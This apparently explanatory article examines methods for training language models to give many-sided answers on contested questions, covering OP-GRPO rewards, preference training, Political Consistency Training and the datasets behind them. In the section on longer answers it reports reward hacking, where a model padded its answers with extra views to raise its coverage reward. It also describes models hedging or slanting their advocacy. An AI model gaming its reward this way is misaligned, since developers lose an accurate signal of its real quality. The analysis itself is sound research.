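The calculation is a simplification, because the actual training used stepped rewards:

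| Share of reference views matched | Coverage reward | Share of generated views that are distinct | Uniqueness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% or less | 0 |
| Under 20% | 0.3 | Over 60%, up to 80% | 0.1 |
| 20% to under 40% | 0.6 | Over 80%, under 100% | 0.2 |
| 40% to under 60% | 0.9 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 60% to under 80% | 1.2 | | |
| 80% or more | 1.5 | | |

The same answer then gets 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6. Fu and colleagues chose a stepped reward so that small fluctuations in similarity wouldn't change it. As a side effect, the model gets the full coverage reward for matching four of five reference views, or eight of ten, and nothing more for matching the rest. The views it leaves out are likely to be the ones it has most trouble generating, which are also the ones a reader is least likely to hear elsewhere.

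### From rewards to new weights

For each question in a subset of 12,000, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and GRPO converts their rewards into relative scores, called advantages:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage determines the credit *c* that each token *t* in answer *i* receives:

$$c_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\hat A_i\cdot\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{for a positive advantage}\\ \hat A_i\cdot\max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{for a negative one}\end{cases}$$

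Here ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The bounds 1 + ε and 1 − ε limit how much one batch of answers can change the model. If ε were 0.2, a token in the best answer would get no more credit once its probability had risen by 20%. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the credit, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, minus the usual KL penalty.

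Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the best answer contains three views that match and one that nobody holds, the update makes all four more probable. The model learns which views tend to go with high rewards only over many groups.

*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* compared two approaches to reinforcement learning on moral reasoning, with rewards based on written criteria. Reward-maximising methods such as GRPO concentrate on the answers with the highest rewards, while distribution-matching methods try to keep a range of good answers probable. Across two model families and two tasks, the reward-maximising methods did as well or better. OP-GRPO has even less need for variety across answers because it trains the model to include several views in each one.

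### Trained models against prompted ones

Fu and colleagues tested their models on OP-V2 situations, using entailment with the reference views, and on OP-Bench. OP-Bench is a version of OvertonBench with changed instructions for the judge, so its scores aren't comparable with those Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported.

| Model | OP-V2, average entailment | OP-V2, share above 0.33 | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
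| Qwen3-8B, default | 21.0 | 16.5% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, explicit prompt | 27.3 | 25.6% | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 78.1% | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, explicit prompt | 34.0 | 47.3% | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 54.4% | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, explicit prompt | 39.2 | 52.4% | 0.441 |

On OP-V2, the prompt improved Qwen3-8B about a quarter as much as training did. The trained model also beat GPT-5.4, which is far stronger in general. The prompted models tended to write longer answers, which gave them more chances to cover a view, so length doesn't explain the trained model's lead. The answers also didn't get worse in other ways, according to GPT-5.4's ratings of their helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 4.73 for the trained model, 4.37 for the prompted Qwen3-8B, and 4.58 for GPT-5.4's own answers.

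The comparison is harder to interpret because the prompts differed. In the default condition, the model had to analyse the topic in a single paragraph. The trained model's prompt was "Provide a structured comprehensive analysis and your opinions on this topic", which might have raised the untrained model's score too.

A bigger problem with the explicit prompt is that it asks for perspectives "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", while the reference views are values, rights and duties. So a good paragraph on the history of car-free streets would add nothing to the score. A prompt that asked for the values, rights and duties at stake would probably have scored higher than 27.3, and higher than 39.2 with GPT-5.4, but Fu and colleagues didn't try one.

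Between situations with five reference views and those with more than ten, the prompted Qwen3-8B lost 34% of its score and the trained one lost 22%. GPT-5.4 with a prompt also lost 22%. The paper's claim that the trained models' scores fall much less steeply as the number of reference views grows is therefore true in comparison with the same model and a prompt, but not in comparison with GPT-5.4.

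The size of the trained model's lead depends on which entailment model does the scoring. On situations with ten reference views, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 25.8 against 17.2 for the prompted version according to one alternative entailment model, a lead of 50%, and 48.9 against 44.3 according to another, a lead of 10%.

### Why the lead shrinks on other questions

On OP-Bench, training still helped all four models that Fu and colleagues trained:

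| Model | Explicit prompt | OP-GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.337 | 0.428 | 0.091 |

Qwen3-8B gained 27% here, compared with 73% on OP-V2, and scored slightly below GPT-5.4 instead of above it. Its gain is also by far the largest of the four, possibly because it started so low. The much smaller Llama model scored 0.394 with the same prompt. On the 15 political questions, the two smallest Qwen models gained only 0.015.

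Sixty questions are too few for a precise comparison. If the difference between two models on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.08. Only Qwen3-8B's gain is larger than that. The other three gains could each be due to chance, though the fact that all three are positive is some evidence of a real improvement. The 0.013 gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 is too small to show which is better.

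The main reason for the smaller gain is probably that OP-V2 supplied the training answers, the reward and the test. One of the paper's sample answers, about playing video games when there is no work to do, shows that a model trained this way learns to list values (happiness, productivity, personal growth, work-life balance, autonomy and responsibility), then rights (to leisure and privacy), then duties (to care for oneself and to contribute). Such an answer has an advantage when the reference views come from the same dataset and use the same kinds of label.

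OP-Bench rewards answers that state people's actual opinions, such as that some gun control is needed but Second Amendment rights still stand. An answer in the OP-V2 style might list a right to self-defence and a duty to protect the public in separate sentences, without stating the opinion that combines them. The explicit prompt's categories also matter less on OP-Bench, because it isn't built around values, rights and duties.

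Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing on new questions and controlling for overlap between sources, and OP-Bench is the only test in the paper that does both. Fu and colleagues also translated their prompts into Chinese, and the trained Qwen2.5-3B still outscored the prompted one, 59.1 to 36.8 with five reference views. When they reworded the prompts in three styles, the scores hardly changed. These results are useful, but both checks still divide issues into views the way OP-V2 does.

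Some of the shrinkage may come from the measure, because OP-Bench scores are close together. Only 0.146 separates the weakest and strongest models in the two tables above, so a gain of 0.091 is large on that scale. It brought an 8-billion-parameter model about level with GPT-5.4, without an instruction to give several perspectives.

### Comparisons that are missing

Fu and colleagues report no score for a model trained with SFT alone. The 16,000 SFT answers already train the model to use the format, give several views, and follow the pattern of values, rights and duties. Some of the final model's lead over the explicit prompt must therefore come from SFT, and possibly most of it.

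There is some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning matters. In one set of ablations, experiments that remove a part of the method to see what it contributes, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with four different matchers:

| Matcher behind the reward | Entailment, 5 reference views | Entailment, 10 reference views |
|---|---|---|
| OP-SBERT with MBGM | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| OP-SBERT without MBGM | 39.4 | 29.8 |
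| Original SBERT with MBGM | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Original SBERT without MBGM | 30.1 | 25.2 |

Only the reward differed between these runs, and the results are up to 24.5 points apart. A good reward may have raised the SFT model's score from about 30, or a bad one may have lowered it from about 50. Fu and colleagues found that the entailment score of the summaries kept rising during training with the full method, which favours the first explanation but doesn't show how large the rise was compared with the effect of SFT.

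The ablation also suggests that small flaws in a measure can matter much more when the measure is used as a training target. Fine-tuning SBERT improved matching only from 91% to 94% in the paraphrase test, but it raised the trained model's score by more than 12 points with five reference views.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, ran a similar experiment with a better set of controls. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks where software can check the answers, such as naming three conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The reward was the number of correct answers in the set *A*, where *Y\** is the set of right answers:

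$$R(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in Y^*]$$

They compared this model with an untrained one and with one they had trained to give a single answer. They prompted all three to give several answers.

| Average number of correct answers per set | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
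| Programming | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

In diagnosis, three quarters of the improvement appeared in a model that had never been rewarded for giving more than one answer, while in programming almost all of it depended on that reward. Developers can't tell how much the special reward contributes without results from an intermediate model like this, and OP-GRPO doesn't include them. The equivalent intermediate model would be the SFT model or one trained with a general reward for quality.

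The other missing comparison is an untrained model with worked examples in its prompt. Three answers from the training set would show the model the categories that the OP-V2 test checks for. This might close a good part of the gap on that test, since so much of the gap seems to depend on following that pattern. The examples would help less on OP-Bench, but the gap there is also smaller. Training took 16,000 example answers and eight H100 GPUs, so a developer would first want to know how well three examples work.

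### Longer answers without the uniqueness reward

When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without the uniqueness reward, its answers began to lengthen after about 20 training steps and kept growing. With the reward, their length settled into a stable range, even though length wasn't part of the prompt or the reward. Fu and colleagues describe the growth as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that the developer didn't intend.

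Suppose an answer has five distinct views and matches three of five reference views. If a sixth view matches a fourth reference view, the answer gains 0.3. If it repeats an earlier view, the answer loses 0.1 of its uniqueness reward, plus up to 0.2 if the wording is nearly identical. Without the uniqueness reward, a reworded repeat would not lower the total, so the model would always have an incentive to add another guess.

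Fu and colleagues also varied the weight of the uniqueness reward:

| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Entailment, 5 reference views | Distinct views | Entailment, 10 reference views | Distinct views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 91.4% | 42.1 | 89.8% |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% | 42.3 | 98.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% | 37.1 | 98.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% | 32.0 | 99.2% |

The longer answers covered no more of the reference views than the shorter ones, yet about 90% of the views in them still counted as distinct. Much of the extra text therefore seems to have been new points that matched no reference view, with a smaller share of paraphrases. Giving uniqueness too much weight did more damage than giving it none. An answer with a single view is perfectly unique, so a model can most safely avoid repetition by giving fewer views.

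Even with the chosen ratio of 5:1, the reward doesn't penalize a new view that matches no reference. In another sample answer, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the model lists 13 views. "Rule of law" and "duty to uphold the law" are separate entries, as are "right to property" and "duty not to steal". One entry objects that the theft might invade the privacy of public officials, which few people would raise. The summary, which is the part a user would read, leaves out equality, one of the more obvious considerations. The coverage reward applies only to the list, and the summary affects the reward only through the small bonus for reusing names.

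Puri and colleagues avoid padding by asking for exactly three answers, so that a wrong answer takes the place of a right one. But the number of views varies between contested questions, so a fixed number would leave out views on some questions and pad the answers to others. A developer could instead subtract something from the reward for every generated view that matches no reference. This penalty would discourage invented views, but also real ones missing from the reference list. Wu and Bodhwani point out that training can't recover options that nobody elicited. The penalty would also teach the model to omit unlisted views that it could already generate.

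## Preference and consistency training for even-handed answers

Preference-based fine-tuning needs only a judgement of which answer is better, so a developer can use it where nobody has written the list of reference views that a coverage reward needs for every question. The judgement can favour answers that present several views, but the best-documented projects have instead used this kind of training to produce statements that a group can agree on and to make models treat political sides evenly.

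### Pairs that favour balance

For the car-free question, a training pair might rank the reply that explains all three positions above the reply that argues for broad expansion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the rewards implied by the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. With *y_w* for the preferred answer and *y_l* for the other, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

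Before training, the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.63 if the many-sided reply becomes twice as likely and the one-sided reply half as likely. It falls by the same amount if the many-sided reply becomes half as likely and the one-sided reply an eighth as likely, because only the ratio between them matters. In the second case, the lost probability goes to replies outside the pair, such as the vague one about a balanced approach that works for everyone. A developer can guard against this by adding pairs that rank the many-sided reply above the vague one. The two replies in a pair should also be about the same length, or the model may just learn to write longer replies.

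The result depends heavily on who ranks the replies. If a share *p* of annotators pick the many-sided reply, the loss is lowest when that reply's implied reward exceeds the other's by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With β = 0.1, a share of 57% multiplies the odds of the many-sided reply by about 20, as in the earlier car-free example, but a share of 90% multiplies them by over three billion. If the developer instead labels the pairs by a rule that always favors the many-sided reply, the loss has no minimum and the gap keeps widening as training continues. A larger β helps when annotators disagree a little (with β = 1, the factor at 90% is only 9), but training on a rule without exceptions also has to be stopped early.

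The other option is to train a separate reward model on the pairs, but a single reward hides disagreement among annotators. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose several weighted reward models instead. If 60% of annotators prefer the case for broad expansion to the case for exemptions, reward models with 60% of the total weight should also score it higher. A developer can fine-tune one language model against each reward model and present their answers together as an Overton-style set. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough to keep the average squared error in these shares below ε, regardless of the number of annotators. The developer still has to train and run several language models, as with Modular Pluralism.

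### Agreement is a different goal

Bakker and colleagues used preferences in 2022 to help small groups in the United Kingdom find common ground. Part of their method was SFT on highly rated statements. The other part was a reward model that predicts how far one person will agree with a statement, given what that person wrote about the question. The whole system works like this:

1. Three to five people write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
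2. The language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model predicts each person's agreement with each candidate.
4. The system averages the predictions and shows the group the candidate with the highest average.

Each participant rated six statements, which gave up to 15 pairs per person for training the reward model. The system used the reward model only to choose among candidate statements, not to update the language model's weights, so it has to write 16 statements for every one it shows.

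People preferred the chosen statements to those of a prompted model more than 70% of the time, and preferred the best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that divided the group, 41% of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. But most of the gain over prompting came from SFT. In a regression on people's agreement ratings, SFT improved on a prompt with worked examples by 0.40, and choosing among 16 candidates added 0.12.

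People can agree on a statement that poorly reflects what they think. In a sample from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, one person wanted lower speed limits to cut pollution and deaths, a second wanted them lower in built-up areas, and a third thought they were mostly fine. The system's statement began by saying that current limits are appropriate, then called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fast driving. It left out that two of the three wanted some limits reduced. An Overton-style answer would have to include this, even if that lowered everyone's agreement.

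How ratings are combined matters in principle. If three people would rate one statement 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5, the average favours the first, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person favours the second. In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between such rules. The statements did depend on the opinions the model read. When the researchers silently left out someone's opinion, that person agreed with the statement less than the people whose opinions were included, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. They also warn that someone could present a consensus as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

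### How Political Consistency Training works

Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training (PCT) to make language models treat the political left and right evenly. It uses reinforcement learning and needs no human annotators. By contrast, Bakker and colleagues' study cost about £46,000, mostly because it relied on thousands of participants.

The prompts start from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model reduced roughly 1,000 topics to about 500 with a clear left and right side in American or Western politics. From these, Phan and colleagues made two sets of 500 prompts:

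- **Helpfulness prompts** ask for one side, in the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a position, policy, movement or person on the left or right.
- **Sentiment prompts** are open, in the form "Tell me about X".

Qwen3-14B was trained with GRPO and LoRA. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each answer on its own during training, although the evaluation compares answers to paired prompts.

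For a helpfulness prompt, the judge gives a score from 0 (a refusal or extreme hedging) to 5 (direct and thoughtful help). The scores 0 to 5 map to rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2. Moving from a partly helpful answer (3) to a helpful one (4) raises the reward by 1.5, three times as much as moving from 2 to 3.

For a sentiment prompt, the judge also reads two anchors, one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. It places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the midpoint earns the most. It gives a second score for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two:

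| Answer to "Tell me about gun control" | Reward for balance | Reward for helpfulness | Product | Sum, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and balanced | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Informative, slightly slanted | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but noncommittal | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Informative, strongly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Broken, with no slant | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the rewards gives a broken answer a total of zero, whereas adding them would give it as much as an informative answer with a strong slant. If the first four answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be 1.65, −0.07, −0.64 and −0.93, so training would reinforce only the informative and balanced one.

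### What the training achieved

GPT-5.5 judged the results on the test of 1,000 paired requests. The last column shows Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose requests have quite different wording:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B with PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
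| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |

Training on about 1,000 prompts raised a fairly small model's scores above those of every company's model on both measures. The only instruction tested in the study, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude, had improved one measure but worsened the other.

The Sentiment Consistency judge rates each pair as free of bias, slightly biased or frequently biased. If these ratings count as 100%, 50% and 0%, the trained model's score of 61.5% means that at least 38% of its pairs still showed some bias. The same model scored 98% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, so that test evidently misses many differences in tone that the stricter judge detects.

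The trained model's lead over other models also depends on the wording of the request. The test uses five templates, one of which, "Tell me how good X is", has the same form as the helpfulness prompts in training. On that template, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency was 62.8%, compared with 44.8% for the next-best model. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than the trained model on requests to argue a position (71.0% to 60.5%) and on requests for a paragraph. But PCT improved Qwen's score by more than 30 points on every template, so the improvement was not limited to the phrasing used in training.

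The results are less encouraging for Overton-style answers. On Anthropic's test, the share of replies that acknowledged an opposing view barely changed, from 39% to 43%. Phan and colleagues regard acknowledging opposing views as a separate matter of style, and they didn't measure how many views an answer covers. Training on the helpfulness prompts may even discourage such acknowledgment, because it rewards the model for answering "Tell me how bad gun control is" with a direct case against gun control. The Google writers who made neutral training answers, by contrast, gave both sides when replying to leading questions.

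Claude's Helpfulness Consistency was 89.6% when the request was to argue a position but 38.9% when it was "Tell me how good X is". Phan and colleagues count the lower score as a fault, but a developer could also see it as a sensible distinction between someone who wants an argument and someone who may want to know what to think.

### Why each reward fails alone

If training rewarded only balanced framing, a model could score highly by hedging on every request. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, comes close to this, with the highest Sentiment Consistency (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%) of the companies' models in the study.

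A model trained only for helpfulness would learn to advocate whatever the user asked for. It could call one side a threat to democracy and the other a policy with some drawbacks when asked to criticize each, since both answers do what the user requested. When asked for evidence that something is good or bad, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 93.4% for helpfulness but only 27.2% for Sentiment Consistency.

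Advocacy doesn't have to be uneven, though. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness on requests to argue a position and 71.0% for Sentiment Consistency. Rewarding helpfulness doesn't encourage a model to treat the sides differently, but it leaves in place any difference the model already has, which was large in Qwen.

Neither reward encourages a third view. For example, the case for exempting delivery vans from car-free streets would fall in the middle of the left-right scale or not on it at all, and an answer that left it out could still earn the maximum reward.

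### The reliance on model judges and generated anchors

Gemini wrote the anchors and scored the training answers, so the model learned Gemini's idea of balance. Phan and colleagues therefore used a different judge for the evaluation, and then repeated it with three more:

| Judge | Sentiment Consistency, Qwen3-14B | With PCT | Average of both measures, with PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 61.5% | 78.3% |
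| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% | 56.6% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 45.2% | 66.2% |

All four judges found a large improvement and ranked the trained model first, which is good evidence that it didn't just learn what Gemini scores highly. They agreed less about the six companies' models in this check, so small differences between those models aren't reliable evidence of a real difference. On the average of both measures, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each ranked itself first among the six, while Gemini ranked GPT-5.5 fourth.

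Agreement between judges can also reflect errors they share, so it doesn't prove they are accurate. In Anthropic's even-handedness test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on only 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* mentions one such error, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The experiment by Stray and colleagues shows how to check a method like PCT by asking people on both sides whether they approve of the answers.

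The anchors are a more serious weakness, because they define what counts as the middle. Suppose slant runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the left anchor is at −8 but the right anchor is only at +4. The midpoint is then −2, so training would push the model towards a mild left-wing slant that the judge would score as perfectly balanced.

To test for this risk, Phan and colleagues had a model audit anchors written by four candidate models. In 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left and right versions were indistinguishable or differed only faintly. Gemini produced usable pairs for 98% of topics, Grok for 99% and Claude for 100%. But the audit covered only whether each anchor leaned in the intended direction and whether the two were clearly different. It didn't cover whether they were equally far from the centre, so it would have passed the pair at −8 and +4. Anchors written by people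 from each side would be a useful check, and Phan and colleagues suggest testing anchors that humans write and label.

The even-handedness result is somewhat reassuring, since that test uses no anchors. The method also moved the model's own policy preferences towards the centre. Both findings concern American politics and single replies. A user who reveals an opinion over a long conversation might still get uneven treatment.

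### What developers say they train and test for

Anthropic has published the most detail. Since early 2024, it has trained Claude to have character traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. The second trait may conflict with Anthropic's aim that Claude make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic hasn't isolated the effect of these traits, because its published scores come from models that also had the system prompt.

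In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that figure. Its own test of two of the models found 34 to 36 of 36 pairs even-handed. That test is too small to confirm or refute the 99%, since even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of 90%.

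A score that close to the maximum leaves little room to show further progress, and many of the test's requests are for one-sided essays or arguments, which is not what people mostly ask Claude for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on its website touch on politics, policy or social issues. Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026) reports that most of these conversations are informational and that some users ask for the arguments for and against a policy. For those users, coverage would be a more relevant measure.

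Phan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tests single answers for five kinds of bias and sets neutrality goals in its Model Spec. OpenAI doesn't check whether its models answer paired requests equally helpfully. In October 2025 the company said GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports an outside audit in which Princeton researchers sent questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 167 people in five states after the November 2026 midterms. When users named a priority and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. Most of the 34 named a Democrat, which isn't proof of bias, since a priority such as the cost of childcare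 may fit one candidate's platform better. The slant of answers also changed when ChatGPT could use its memory of the user, by slightly more than it varies between attempts. The change tended to favour the user's own party, but that tendency was small enough to be due to chance. A test on prompts without a user history can't detect these effects of memory.

Much less is public about Meta. Stray and colleagues list it among the companies that tune their models against neutrality tests. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) compared the companies' election policies in *AI Election Policy* and found nothing specific to Meta's AI assistant. Of the policies they quote, Google's is closest to an Overton-style goal, since Google promises answers that "offer a range of perspectives".

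Stray and colleagues object that the tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are opaque, consider only the American left and right, and don't ask people to evaluate the answers. The first objection is too harsh on Anthropic, which has released its prompts and grading instructions and allowed Phan and colleagues to run the same test on other models. The other two objections do apply to Anthropic's test.

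These companies also have a commercial reason to care about neutrality. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, and Stray and colleagues say developers responded by tuning their models. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic's publication of its even-handedness results in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

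## What the training data must contain

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers, a coverage reward needs reference views, and preference training needs judgements. In each case, the questions should be truly contested, the views should be ones that people hold, each view should be stated fairly and counted only once, and the data should include judgements from the people concerned. Each of the best-known datasets meets only some of these requirements.

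### Contested questions

A model trained on answers that give several views on settled questions learns false balance. Developers often avoid this by choosing topics from existing lists of controversies, as Hoffmann's team at Google did. Such lists include gun control but leave out everyday questions that people disagree about without calling them controversial.

People seem to want different answers to many ordinary prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts about everyday uses of a chatbot, such as writing help and travel tips, and picked a favourite from four answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions: traditional against secular values, or survival (economic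 and physical security) against self-expression. In all five countries the typical participant was near the middle, but a substantial share preferred each combination of values. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

A developer can therefore find contested questions by asking people as well as by looking at the topic. Someone still has to check the evidence, since people also disagree about settled facts.

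### Views that people hold

The training data for OP-GRPO, the method that rewards a model for covering more views, comes from ValuePrism. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built this dataset in three steps:

1. They filtered 1.3 million situations that users had typed into the demo of Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, and kept 31,000.
2. They had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, with a short explanation of each.
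3. They had people check a tenth of the results.

This produced 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation. All three annotators approved 91% of the entries they checked. The annotators could also add anything missing, and did 0.35% of the time.

The 91% is good evidence that the entries are relevant, but the 0.35% is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because thinking of an entry that GPT-4 left out is harder than approving one it wrote. Later work on the same data suggests that many views were missing. After Fu and colleagues removed duplicates, 3,284 situations had only three or four views left. Qwen3-14B wrote about 4,000 more to bring each list up to five, and human reviewers kept them after light editing.

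In a separate check, 613 people from a wide range of social groups said whether they agreed with 683 of the entries, and their answers didn't differ significantly between groups. This suggests that no group rejected GPT-4's lists outright. But two residents can agree that safety and freedom of movement matter and still disagree about car-free streets, because they weigh the two differently. ValuePrism doesn't record how people weigh values, so it can't show which positions they hold.

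### Distinct views

Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective in two increases its influence in any system that weights perspectives equally, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A duplicate reference view similarly gives an answer double credit.

ValuePrism is prone to duplicates because a value, a right and a duty can all express the same concern. In one example from *Value Kaleidoscope*, a model trained on the dataset listed rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws as three separate reasons against "driving at the maximum speed of the road". If "maximum speed" means the speed limit, none of the three is a reason against it.

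Fu and colleagues cleaned the data as follows:

1. They rewrote each entry as a sentence beginning "In the perspective of", which gave them a first version, OP-V1, with 31,028 situations.
2. A small similarity model compared every pair of explanations within a situation and flagged those that scored above 0.65. They set this threshold low so that the model would flag too many pairs and not too few.
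3. Qwen3-14B judged each flagged pair three times. If it called the pair redundant at least twice, they deleted one of the two sentences. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, it was right about 90% of the time.
4. They discarded the 247 situations with only one or two views left, and topped up those with three or four.

The result, OP-V2, has 30,781 situations. The share with no redundant views rose from 48.0% to 90.8%, which leaves about 2,800 situations with at least one repeat. The true number may be higher, because Fu and colleagues measured the improvement with much the same tools they used for the cleaning, and repeats that both tools missed the first time would probably be missed again.

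Cleaning can also remove too much. A judge that must answer yes or no might treat "exempt delivery vans" and "exempt disabled drivers" as the same view, and an answer could then get full credit without mentioning disabled drivers.

### What makes a reference view human

GPT-4 wrote the views in OP-V2 that came from ValuePrism, and Qwen3-14B wrote the additions, although Fu and colleagues call the entries "human reference perspectives" and describe the ValuePrism views as "human-authored". People wrote the situations and reviewed some of the views.

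A view could count as human because a person proposed it, because people hold it, or because people who read it find it relevant. The checks on ValuePrism mostly show that readers find its views relevant, and only for part of the data. This is some evidence that the views are valid, but little evidence that the list covers the views people hold, because nobody asked people for their own views and then checked whether the list included them. OvertonBench, by contrast, starts from statements its participants wrote.

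Views written by a model can still be useful, because GPT-4 can probably list more considerations than most individuals would think of. Sorensen and colleagues report that it did so in their early tests. But a coverage reward based on its lists trains a model to reproduce GPT-4's selection of considerations, and a test built from the same lists can't detect what they omit.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed each view, who validated it, and any disagreement about whether it is defensible. With those records, a developer could check whether a model's coverage is lower for views that people proposed than for machine-written ones.

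### Candidate answers that differ

Preference data can also leave out views, even though real people make every judgement. They usually choose among model-written answers, so they can't express a preference for a view that none of the answers contains.

Suppose ten residents, split in the same way as the city in the car-free example, rate four answers. All four argue for closing more streets and differ only in the reason they give:

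| Resident's own view | A: safer | B: cleaner air | C: quieter | D: good for shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly (5 people) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expand with exemptions (3 people) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep current access (2 people) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The two people who want to keep current access choose D because it at least mentions the shops they worry about. Their votes put D first, so training makes the model more likely to say that closing streets is good for shops, nearly the opposite of what they think. Recruiting more people like them would make this worse. If B and C had argued for exemptions and for current access, the same ten people could have shown that half of them don't want broad expansion.

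The problem also affects the form of the answer. If a model gives an Overton-style answer 10% of the time, only 34% of sets of four independent samples contain one, so nobody can choose such an answer in the other 66%.

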